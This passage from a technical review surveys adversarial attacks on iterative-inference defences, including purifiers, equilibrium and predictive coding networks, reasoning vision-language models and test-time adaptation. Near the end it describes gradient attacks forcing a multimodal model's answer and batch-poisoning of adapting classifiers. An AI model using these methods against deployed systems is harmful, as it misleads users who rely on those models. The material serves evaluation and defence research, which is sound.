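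This simple form of BPDA assumes the defence returns something close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but not of diffusion models, which noticeably change even unaltered images. An attacker facing a diffusion model needs the true slope through every step.

Backpropagation can compute that slope, but it normally stores the intermediate results of every step, so a long search fills the memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps on a defence that takes 1,500. The paper instead used gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image and the random noise at each step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time. This takes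 about twice as long but gives almost exactly the same slope.

Earlier researchers often saved memory by approximating the gradient. For example, the adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the final state, and errors in the numerical solver can make the result inaccurate.

Random noise is another obstacle. If a search adds noise, it takes a different path on every run, even for the same image, so a slope computed for one path may be wrong for the next. Attackers therefore usually average the slope over 10 to 30 runs.

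### Deep equilibrium models

The formula for a deep equilibrium model's gradient is correct only if the solver has reached a fixed point. Suppose a layer with one unit repeatedly replaces its state z with 3z + x, where x is the input. Starting from 0, the state goes to x, then 4x, then 13x, so raising x raises the state. But the fixed point is at −x/2, so the formula gives a slope of −½, and an attacker who uses it moves the input in the wrong direction.

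Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found what looks like the same problem in real models. They adversarially trained equilibrium models on CIFAR-10, some with the fixed-point formula for the gradient and others by backpropagating through a few extra steps of the layer (unrolling).

With the formula, the model did not reach a fixed point within eight solver steps. The difference between the state and the layer's output stayed above 75 percent of the output's size throughout those steps, and the solver needed 18 steps to reach a fixed point. With unrolling, eight steps were enough, and the difference fell to 4 percent.

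The model that hadn't settled gave very different results depending on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24 |
| PGD, 10 steps, slope from the formula | 79.97 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, slope from the formula | 80.10 |
| PGD, 10 steps, slope from unrolling | 37.07 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, slope from unrolling | 36.39 |
| Square, which uses no slopes | 5.95 |

With the formula, the attack made the images slightly easier to classify, as one would expect if the formula's gradients often pointed the wrong way. Running the attack a hundred times longer didn't help. Square only tries out changes and uses the network's outputs, so it should do worse than an attack that uses the weights. Athalye and colleagues list better results from an attack like Square as a warning sign of gradient obfuscation.

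An ordinary attack can make a network look more robust than it is, even when its solver converges. Yang and colleagues took a model trained with 50 solver steps and used an early state as its output. Its accuracy was 75.25 percent under an ordinary attack, which computes the gradient at the final state, but 12.44 percent when they estimated gradients at the intermediate states instead.

They then compared ordinary networks with models of the same size trained by unrolling. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks, which used either PGD or AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks that includes Square. The averaged versions classify an image from the average of all the solver's states. The figures for the ordinary networks come from an earlier study.

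| Network | Parameters | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (feedforward) | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Equilibrium model, final state | 10 million | 78.03 | 42.67 | 37.27 |
| Equilibrium model, averaged | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (feedforward) | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Equilibrium model, final state | 48 million | 82.92 | 48.58 | 43.97 |
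| Equilibrium model, averaged | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that equilibrium models are about as robust as ordinary feedforward networks. This is fair for the averaged versions, whose worst results are within about 1.5 percentage points of those of the feedforward networks. However, the final state, which is the models' usual output, is clearly less robust.

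The robustness also seems to come from adversarial training rather than from settling into a fixed point. An equilibrium model with ordinary training classified 92.53 percent of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

### Cleaning an image before classifying it

Searching can also serve as a separate defence, called purification. A program first changes the image to remove the attacker's alterations, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. Purification is attractive because it could protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

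Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, made the first strong claim for purification with an energy-based model. They trained the model to give natural images low energy and found that altered images tended to have slightly higher energy. Their purifier starts from the image it receives and takes 1,500 noisy steps toward lower energy. Over many steps, the image gradually loses its original details, including the attacker's alterations. If the search runs too long, the image also loses the features that make its subject recognizable. Searches of 100 steps or fewer gave almost no protection, while 1,500 steps gave a good balance.

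The unprotected classifier was right on 95.3 percent of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. Purification lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84.12 percent but raised accuracy under attack to 54.90 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for a well-known adversarially trained network. Hill and colleagues used BPDA with slopes averaged over 15 runs, which they called the strongest known attack on defences of this type. They didn't compute slopes through all 1,500 purification steps.

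Diffusion models soon became the more popular purifiers. They add noise to the image, then remove it over many steps with a trained denoising network. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. A diffusion purifier doesn't have to lower an energy at each step, but it is just as hard to attack properly.

### What stronger attacks found

Three groups have retested purifiers and related defences with better gradients. The table shows the defences' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original or a weaker attack and under the best new one.

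| Defence | Tested by | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues | Croce and colleagues | 69.71 | 33.7 |
| Purifier of Shi and colleagues, which makes predictions consistent | Croce and colleagues | 51.02 | 3.7 |
| AID-purifier, which lowers a learned "altered image" score | Croce and colleagues | 52.65 | 43.8 |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.38 | 46.84 |
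| GDMP, a diffusion purifier that stays close to the input | Lee and Kim | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 70.64 | 42.75 |
| Energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues, retrained | Du and colleagues | 49.80 | 6.08 |

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that iterate during inference. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four made an already robust classifier weaker. For example, the classifier behind AID-purifier scored 49.3 percent by itself and 43.8 percent with the defence. Inference with the defences also took between 2 and 518 times as much computation.

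One defence in their study adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it has already chosen. This almost never changes the answer, so it can rarely correct a wrong one, but it does flatten the gradients that attackers use. Its designers reported an accuracy of 79.2 percent. Under an attack that uses only the chosen labels, accuracy was 66.6 percent with or without the defence.

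*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) attacked diffusion purifiers through a shortened copy of the noise-removal process, which fits in memory. Its tests of GDMP show how a weak attack can mislead designers. Three versions of GDMP scored between 74 and 76 percent under BPDA, so the differences between them seemed unimportant. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, they scored 38.44, 24.06 and 6.88 percent.

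They also designed their own purifier, which scored 88.40 percent under BPDA and 55.82 percent under their stronger attack. The second score was better than DiffPure's but worse than those of adversarially trained classifiers of the same size, the best of which reached about 66 percent. Combining the two approaches didn't help. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of one adversarially trained classifier lowered its score from 69.03 to 58.24 percent, and to 52.97 percent when the purifier used more noise.

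### The full-gradient test of 2026

Du, Hill and colleagues ran the first full-gradient attack on the energy-based purifier from *Stochastic Security*. But on the original model, the exact gradient gave the attack no advantage over the BPDA approximation, which ignores the search. The model's network used an activation function made of two straight lines, so its energy is made of flat pieces, each with a constant slope. A small change to the image therefore passes through a search step unchanged. The exact derivative of the step is then 1, which makes the full gradient the same as BPDA's.

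They got around this by training a version with a smooth activation function. Its accuracy was 49.80 percent under BPDA and 6.08 percent under an attack using full gradients. Du and colleagues emphasize the larger drop from 54.90 to 6.08 percent, but that compares two different models as well as two attacks. The fairer comparison, within the smooth model, still shows a drop of almost 44 percentage points. Attacking the original model with gradients from the smooth version could show whether the original is equally weak.

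The diffusion purifiers kept more of their robustness. DiffPure classified 42.75 percent of attacked images correctly, although Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64 percent using the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) had already reported 45.83 percent with full gradients, so the result seems fairly reliable. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a smaller permitted change, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from a reported 40.93 percent to 22 percent for one classifier, and from 44.39 percent to 34 percent for another. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

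These tests are slow. One experiment on 510 CIFAR-10 images took four and a half days for the energy-based purifier and nine days for DiffPure. Faster approximations tend to overstate how robust the defence is.

### Counting random failures

When a defence is random, researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels an altered image in 10 percent of runs, even after a purifier has processed it. If the defender averages the classifier's outputs over many runs, the answer will probably be right. If the defender uses a single run each time and the attacker can submit the image 20 times, the probability of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

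A single run per image can therefore make a defence look too strong or too weak. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. Its accuracy was 48.33, 56.67 and 58.33 percent when they scored one run per image. Averaging 50 runs per image narrowed the range to between 55.00 and 58.33 percent. They also found that in some earlier attacks, an image counted as broken as soon as one random run misclassified it, which overstates the attack's success if the defender averages over several runs.

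*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a single run underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit an image. It also found that averaging gradients over runs can weaken an attack. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) goes further, attributing the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and single-run tests.

Part of the protection may come from the randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew which random numbers the purifier would use. The paper concludes that these purifiers mainly make the attacker's direction unreliable and do little to remove the alterations. This still helps against an attacker who can't predict the noise, but designers of purifiers had claimed a different kind of protection.

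New defences keep appearing, and their tests vary in quality. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23 percent across three kinds of alteration, but its test relies on BPDA. *TARO* (2026) also tests against an attack from *DiffBreak* that makes smooth, natural-looking changes instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0 percent against this attack, while *TARO*'s own purifier did much better. That result is encouraging, but other researchers have broken many defences that passed their designers' tests.

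### What a fair evaluation should report

- **The attacker's limits.** These include how much the image may change, whether the attacker knows the random numbers, and how often they can resubmit an image.
- **The source of the gradients.** Attackers should use the full gradient through every step where they can, and check that it is informative. If they approximate it, they should try several approximations, as well as attacks that use no gradients.
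- **Whether the search settles.** For an equilibrium model, this means measuring the distance to a fixed point on attacked images as well as ordinary ones.
- **The number of steps on each side.** The defender's search and the attacker's copy of it may have different lengths. Lee and Kim found that a longer copy usually helped the attacker slightly but sometimes made the attack worse, so testers should try several lengths.
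- **Repeated random runs.** The report should give accuracy when the defender averages many runs, and the chance that at least one of several single runs fails.
- **The classifier without the defence.** Its accuracy, with and without an attack, shows whether the search added any protection, and its running time shows what that protection cost.

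## How well energy-based and predictive coding networks resist attack

A purifier runs a search before passing the input to an ordinary classifier. Other networks search as part of classifying, and some researchers expect this to make them naturally robust. They hypothesize that the network will settle into the same low-energy state even if its input is slightly disturbed, as a ball pushed a little way up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Most tests of this idea date from 2021 to 2024, and many used weaker attacks than the ones that broke the purifiers.

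### What the landscape would have to look like

A purifier moves the image itself downhill in energy, like a ball rolling into a valley. This works only if every image in a valley deserves the same label and the valley extends further around each natural image, in every direction, than the attacker can move it. The attacker will choose the direction where the valley is narrowest.

In most networks that search for a label, however, the image stays fixed while a hidden state moves. Altering the image then changes the landscape under the ball. Suppose an image consists of a single number x, and a hidden state s starts at 0 and goes downhill in small steps on

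E(x, s) = s⁴/4 − s²/2 − xs.

The network answers "cat" if its state s settles at a positive value and "dog" if it settles at a negative one. The energy landscape has valleys near s = 1 and s = −1, and the input x tilts it towards one of them. When x is 0.3, s settles at about 1.13. If an attacker lowers x to 0.2, s settles at about 1.09, so the network seems to absorb most of the disturbance. But if the attacker lowers x to −0.1, s settles at about −1.05 and the answer changes to "dog".

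The answer depends only on the sign of x, so a feedforward network that computed only that sign would be exactly as robust, although its output might look less stable. The search can't return to the original reading because it starts at s = 0 and has no information about the original image. If it had started at s = 1, it would have settled at 0.95 and the answer would still have been "cat", but image classifiers normally start from scratch with each image.

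Settling therefore helps only if the learned landscape puts the boundary between answers further from natural images than a feedforward network would.

### Adding feedback to a trained classifier

A predictive coding network that predicts from image to label gives the same answer as a forward pass, so optimizing during inference can't add any protection. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added predictions in the opposite direction to two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They kept the classifiers' weights fixed and trained extra layers to reconstruct each stage's activity from that of the next.

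At each step, the activity of a stage becomes

Each stage's new activity is 0.8 × (feedforward input) + 0.1 × (prediction from the next stage) + 0.1 × (old activity) − 0.01 × (slope of the reconstruction error).

At step 0, the network is identical to the original classifier. The classifier's weights stay the same at every step, so the comparison varies only the number of steps. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet photographs with random noise added.

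| Noise level | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
| 0.5 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

The steps helped most under heavy noise but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. Across 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and compression, they did not help overall until Choksi and colleagues tuned the coefficients on noisy images.

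To test deliberate attacks, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every step, then tried to make it give a particular wrong label. The attacks succeeded somewhat less often after more steps, with a few exceptions. The gain was small, since a slightly larger alteration fooled the network again. They describe their networks as "far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses" and think adding adversarial training could help. They didn't compare their networks with adversarially trained ones.

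The researchers attacked the network separately at each step, but didn't say whether the gradients passed through all the earlier steps. An attack that uses only the network's chosen labels also tended to succeed less often, so missing gradients probably don't explain the whole effect. However, they ran that attack on only 100 images and one of the networks.

Choksi and colleagues also found that the apparent benefit of iteration in an earlier predictive coding network came from comparing it with a poorly tuned feedforward version. The network had seemed to raise accuracy on a set of small photographs from about 60 percent to more than 70 percent over six steps. When they tuned the feedforward version better and added normalization layers, it averaged 72 percent, about the same as the network with feedback.

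### Correcting the image first

Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used a predictive coding network to purify altered images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. They trained the network on a tenth of the data. To purify an image, they first held its pixels fixed while the network's activities settled, then let the pixels and activities change together to lower the energy.

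The table shows the percentage of attacks that fooled an ordinary convolutional network, on images that the predictive coding network had classified correctly before the attack. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Attack | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 73.95 | 11.60 |
| MNIST | Average of three simpler gradient attacks | 22.41 | 16.46 |
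| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 99.96 | 17.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of three simpler gradient attacks | 76.13 | 53.23 |

The correction worked much better against the Carlini–Wagner attack, probably because that attack looks for the smallest alteration that fools the classifier. The altered image then lies just across the decision boundary, so a small change may bring it back. Blurring the image also restored many correct answers, though usually fewer than the correction did. The other attacks, including PGD, can push an image well past the boundary, and Ganjidoost and Orchard describe their method as ineffective against them.

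One explanation for the failures is that settling moves an image toward the bottom of whichever energy valley it is in. If an altered "2" is still in the valley of 2s, settling brings it back toward a normal 2. If the alteration has pushed it into the valley of 3s, settling strengthens the attack by making the image look even more like a 3.

On CIFAR-10, the predictive coding network classified only 22.59 percent of images correctly. Yet even on images that it had misclassified, the correction cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100 to 8 percent. The network apparently doesn't need to classify an image correctly to undo a very small alteration, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from disturbing the attacker's carefully chosen pixel values.

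The attacks targeted only the ordinary classifier, not the correction. An attacker who knew about the correction could include it in the gradient calculation, as later researchers did with other purifiers. Ganjidoost and Orchard's results don't include an adversarially trained classifier, so they can't show whether the correction defends better than adversarial training.

### Networks trained by equilibrium propagation

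Better evidence comes from Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, who sent their attacks through the search. They studied networks in which neighbouring layers influence each other in both directions. A function Φ measures how well the activities of neighbouring layers match, given the weights between them. With the image x fixed, the network repeatedly replaces its state s with the slope of Φ:

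s ← ∂Φ(x, s)/∂s.

This update is gradient descent with step size 1 on the energy ½‖s‖² − Φ(x, s), so its fixed points are where the energy's gradient with respect to s is zero.

Equilibrium propagation trains such a network by comparing settled states. For example, suppose Φ = wxs, with a single weight w = 1 and input x = 1, so the state s settles at 1. If the right answer is 2, training adds a weak pull of strength 0.1 towards 2, and the state settles at 1.091. With an equally strong push away from 2, it settles at 0.889. The weight changes in proportion to the difference between these two states divided by 0.2, which is 1.01. Backpropagation with half the squared error would give 1. Equilibrium propagation needs only the settled states, which makes it attractive for specialized low-power chips.

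Mansingh and colleagues trained networks with four such layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They compared these networks with ordinary convolutional networks, adversarially trained ones and a small vision transformer. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The columns give the largest change allowed to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

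| Network | No attack | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 67 | 38 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Vision transformer | 59 | 35 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64 | 51 | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| Adversarially trained, smaller changes | 62 | 60 | 51 | 28 | 17 |
| Adversarially trained, larger changes | 56 | 57 | 51 | 35 | 26 |

The settling network did clearly better than the ordinary one when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1 or 3. It had no advantage when changes of up to 8, the standard limit on CIFAR-10, were allowed. Adversarial training did better than the settling network at every attack strength.

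Mansingh and colleagues present the settling networks more favourably, as comparable to adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the settling network's accuracy averaged 58 percent over all attacks and strengths, compared with 61 percent for the best adversarially trained network and 43 percent for the ordinary one. But this average includes many very weak attacks, which a network can resist without being much use as a defence.

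In the CIFAR-10 results, the settling network's accuracies under AutoAttack are identical, at all four strengths, to its accuracies under another attack with a different kind of limit. One set is probably a copying error, because such a match is unlikely to happen by chance.

Settling doesn't seem to have hidden the gradients. Mansingh and colleagues computed them exactly and attacked the network after different numbers of settling steps. Attacks became more successful as the network approached its fixed point, and their success levelled off at about 60 to 70 steps. Hidden gradients should have made the attacks less successful. Mansingh and colleagues warn that earlier test results for *Predify* could be misleading because the tests covered very few steps.

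Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the settling network was the most robust on CIFAR-100. At the strongest setting it classified 29 percent of images correctly, compared with 13 percent for the vision transformer and about 5 percent for the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, where adversarial training also did badly, the vision transformer, a feedforward network, did best, with 21 percent against 8 percent for the settling network.

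The settling network's clearest advantage was against ordinary corruption, where it did better than all the others on every kind tested except changes in contrast. It also kept 88 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the adversarially trained networks fell to 82 and 74 percent.

It remains unclear how much of this comes from settling, because the ordinary network also had no feedback connections, learned by backpropagation and used extra normalization layers. Mansingh and colleagues suggest that their networks have wide valleys, and propose that future work measure how likely a disturbed image is to settle into the same state as the original. Even if that probability were very high, an attacker would only have to find one of the exceptions.

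### Predictive coding that changes only the weights

*Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz, 2022) tested networks that classify linked items. In its main datasets, the items are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the networks predict each paper's topic. An attacker can add or remove links, or change a paper's recorded features.

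Researchers trained networks of the same structure with predictive coding and with backpropagation. Since settling doesn't change these classifiers' answers, any difference in robustness must come from the learned weights.

The number of settling steps used in training can affect the learned weights. Byiringiro and colleagues compared networks trained on citation graphs with 12 and 36 steps. Training with 36 steps made the network more robust when attackers changed a paper's own links and features, but 12 steps worked better when they changed only its neighbours.

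The main test used Nettack, which designs changes to fool a separate stand-in model and then applies them to the real one. The attacker could make one to five changes per paper. The score multiplies the accuracy at each number of changes by that number and adds up the results, so a perfect score is 15.

| Dataset | Ordinary graph network | Graph network designed for robustness | Predictive coding |
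|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| CiteSeer | 1.98 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| PubMed | 1.14 | 1.48 | 4.21 |

Predictive coding did best on all three datasets, but even its score on PubMed corresponds to a weighted accuracy of only 28 percent. The figures for the other two networks come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Nettack also uses a stand-in model, so this is a weak test of what an attacker with full access could do.

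In another test, the attack chose its changes using gradients. On Cora, accuracy after one change was 78.3 percent with predictive coding and 73.0 percent with backpropagation. After three changes, accuracy was nearly the same, at 42.3 and 42.4 percent. On CiteSeer, predictive coding was still 3 to 5 points more accurate after three or more changes, but results varied by about that much or more from run to run.

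Attackers can also corrupt the data before training. When they altered links in the Cora dataset at a rate of 25 percent, a graph network trained with predictive coding reached 54.3 percent accuracy, compared with 44.2 percent for one trained with backpropagation. Backpropagation did better on a second type of graph network, which uses attention, with 54.8 percent accuracy against 49.7 percent. On PubMed, predictive coding was 2 to 4 points more accurate for both types.

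These results suggest that predictive coding can produce more robust weights, but not reliably. Byiringiro and colleagues compared predictive coding with a network designed to be robust, but not with adversarial training.

### Classifiers as energy models

Byiringiro and colleagues were partly following Grathwohl and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that an ordinary classifier can double as an energy-based model. A classifier gives each label y a score f_y(x). The energy of an image with its label is then E(x, y) = −f_y(x), and the energy of the image alone is

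E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)),

with the sum running over all labels. The usual classification loss is the difference, E(x, y) − E(x).

As with other energies, adding the same amount to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't determine which images have low energy. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore also fitted the energy to the images. According to a summary by Byiringiro and colleagues, this joint training improved both robustness and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy).

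The formula for the loss also shows why low energy can be a poor sign of a sensible reading. An attacker can raise the loss by either raising E(x, y) or lowering E(x). Suppose a picture of a cat has scores of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so its energy is about −5. If an attack changes the scores to 4 and 9, the classifier answers "dog", and the energy of the image falls to about −9. Undoing this attack would raise the energy, so a search for lower energy would not favor it. Joint training can prevent such cases only if its own search finds them and the training raises their energy.

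Adversarial training also searches for images the network handles badly, but only near real ones. It therefore shapes the energies in the region where attackers operate, while joint training has to cover a much larger space. This may be one reason adversarial training is such a strong defence.

A jointly trained classifier can still compute its label in one pass. When it does, an attack has no inference loop to pass through, and any gain in robustness comes from training.

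### What the 2024 theorem bounds

A mathematical guarantee would be more convincing than any of these experiments. Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, claim one that covers changes to a network's inputs, weights and initial activities, but their robustness theorem is about the weights.

Let W* be the weights that training is converging to. If something pushes the weights a small distance ΔW away and training continues, the theorem states that after time t

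‖W(t) − W*‖ ≤ C e^(−λt) ‖ΔW‖ + O(ε).

Here C and λ are positive constants, and ε is the size of the push. The network's input doesn't appear in the formula. Other theorems in the paper use the symbol x, but Mali and colleagues note that it stands for the network's internal activities rather than its input.

Stable weights don't imply robust answers. Suppose a network has a single weight W, its output is Wx, and it trains on one pair, with input 1 and answer 100. The loss is ½(W − 100)². If something pushes W to 101, continued training brings it back exponentially, to about 100.007 after time 5. But a change of 0.01 in the input still changes the output by 1.

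The bound is also too weak to guarantee exponential convergence, although Mali and colleagues say it does. Its last term is proportional to the push and doesn't shrink with time. For example, if the two parts of the energy, the loss and the remaining prediction errors, both equal W⁴, then all the conditions listed in the theorem hold, with W* = 0. But after a push of 0.1, W is still at 0.024 at time 100, and it approaches zero only in proportion to 1/√t.

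Stable weights could be useful on chips whose stored values drift, provided the network keeps training. But an attacker usually faces a network whose training has ended. Limiting the damage would require a bound on how far the output can move when the input changes by a permitted amount. A predictive coding classifier would have the same bound as a feedforward network with the same weights. Predictive coding might lead to weights with a better bound, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

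The main experiments in the paper measure accuracy and training speed. On CIFAR-10, for example, predictive coding reached its best result after 62 passes through the data, compared with 74 for backpropagation. This supports the claims about convergence but is not evidence about how well the networks resist attack.

### Whether more computation helps

Some newer studies test whether large models become more robust when they compute for longer. These models use the extra computation to process a longer prompt or write out more reasoning, not to descend an energy. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues found longer reasoning to be a good defence against many text attacks, but much less effective against altered images. The success rate of image attacks on a version of OpenAI's o1 model fell only from 46 percent to 39 percent with the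 most reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps more when the training data resemble the attacked inputs. They tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had light adversarial training in its image encoder, and one had heavy adversarial training throughout.

In one task, a model had to name the shape of a ball while an attacker used gradients through the whole model to alter the image so that the model would answer "cube". As a defence, the prompt told the model to trust a written description if it conflicted with the image, and repeated that description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed to succeed across this and similar tasks.

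| Adversarial training | Change of up to 16, no defence | Change of up to 16, five repeats | Change of up to 64, no defence | Change of up to 64, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

When the attacker was allowed larger changes, the defence more than doubled the work needed to fool the heavily trained model but barely changed it for the untrained one. The lightly trained model benefited much more when the changes were smaller, and so closer to those it was trained on. These numbers measure the attacker's effort, though, and an attacker can run more steps.

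McDonald and colleagues also let the models reason in writing about 200 altered images. Accuracy rose from 38 to 44.5 percent without adversarial training, from 56 to 65.5 percent with light training, and from 62 to 73 percent with heavy training. They count only the last two gains as statistically significant. With only 200 images, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 could easily be due to chance, so this test is weaker evidence than the table.

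Larger size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. On altered images, reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model only from 27 to 27.5 percent, and of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13 to 18 percent. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, gained significantly from thousands of words of reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained its image encoder. They cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that more reasoning can increase the risk when attackers can read it or when the model acts autonomously.

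Extra steps of energy descent might likewise help only where training has already shaped the energy around altered inputs. The Energy-Based Transformer would be a natural model for testing this, but published attacks on it are hard to find. Gladstone and colleagues showed that more steps can improve its predictions on unfamiliar data, but this doesn't test resistance to attack, because nobody chose those data to mislead the model.

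Gladstone and colleagues' model should be easier to attack than a purifier with 1,500 steps. Its training already sends gradients through the two or three steps of the search, so an attacker would only need to extend them to the input. For text, the attacker would also have to turn those gradients into changes of whole tokens. Gladstone and colleagues built one version that predicts the next token and another that processes the whole input at once and can fill in missing parts. The second version could allow attacks on images, where small continuous changes are possible.

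### How much of the gain comes from settling

*Predify* isolates the effect of iteration best, because it runs the same classifier with and without the extra steps. The steps helped noticeably under heavy random noise and slightly under attack. The graph networks' uneven gains must come from training. The larger gains of equilibrium propagation could come from iteration or training. Training the same network by backpropagating through its settling steps would help separate the two.

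When researchers have run strong attacks through the whole inference loop, settling has protected networks mainly against small alterations. Deep equilibrium models seem to owe their robustness to adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore a better starting point than settling for defending against deliberate attacks today, whether or not the network iterates. The evidence for settling is stronger against ordinary noise, which Mansingh and colleagues' networks handled well without the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

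## When the weights change during inference

A network that searches by changing its answer or its activities still uses the weights that its developers tested. Test-time training instead changes the weights with gradient steps before the model answers a user, so nobody has tested the model that results. How much this matters depends on how long each update lasts and which users share it.

### Who an update can affect

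If the program restores the original weights after each answer, an update can affect only the user whose input caused it. The system, including the update, is still a fixed function of the input, apart from any random choices. Developers can therefore test it in the usual way, as long as they leave the updates on.

Test-time adaptation is harder to test. It adjusts a model to the unlabelled inputs the model receives in use, usually in batches that may come from many users. The model's output for one input then depends on the other inputs in its batch.

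If updates persist, they affect everyone who uses the model later. Each answer then depends on every input since the last reset, and tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible histories. A chat service could limit this by keeping separate updates for each conversation.

| When the program discards the update | Who it can affect | What a test has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| After one answer | The user who sent the input | The input |
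| After one conversation | The same user, in later answers | The whole conversation |
| After one batch | Everyone with an input in the batch | The input and the rest of the batch |
| At the next reset, or never | All users until then | Everything since the last reset |

Some methods combine these lifetimes. Tent, a widely used way to adapt image classifiers, recalculates certain averages for each batch, but it also takes a gradient step whose changes to the weights carry over to the next batch.

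### How one image can change the answer to another

Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which subtract an average from each unit's value and divide by a measure of spread. The averages normally come from training and stay fixed. Test-time adaptation often replaces them with averages over the current batch, which helps if, for example, all the photographs are foggy.

Suppose a unit has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for five photographs, and the classifier labels a photograph "cat" if its value is above average and "dog" otherwise. The average is 3, so the photograph with the value 4 is labeled "cat". If an attacker replaces the last photograph with one that has a value of 20, the average rises to 6, and the photograph with the value 4 is labeled "dog" even though it hasn't changed.

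Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how often this attack works on real classifiers. They tested it on standard photo datasets corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage, in batches of 200 images. In each trial they randomly chose another user's image and a wrong label, and the attacker tried to make the classifier give the image that label by adding malicious images to the batch. The table shows the range of success rates, in percent, across six adaptation methods.

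| Dataset | 5% of batch malicious | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (375 trials) | 92.8–99.5 | 100 | Not given |
| CIFAR-100-C (750 trials) | 26.1–46.8 | 71.6–93.7 | 99.9–100 |
| CIFAR-10-C (750 trials) | 23.2–25.9 | 45.7–55.5 | 82.9–92.8 |

With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack nearly always succeeded on ImageNet-C but succeeded only about one time in four on CIFAR-10-C. Wu and colleagues also tried attacking everyone in the batch at once. Making 10 percent of the images malicious raised Tent's error rate on the other users' ImageNet-C images from 45 to 75 percent.

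This attacker was very powerful, with access to the model's current weights and to all the other images in the batch. The malicious images didn't have to look natural. When Wu and colleagues allowed only barely visible changes, the attacker needed 32 malicious images per batch to succeed almost every time.

### A less powerful attacker

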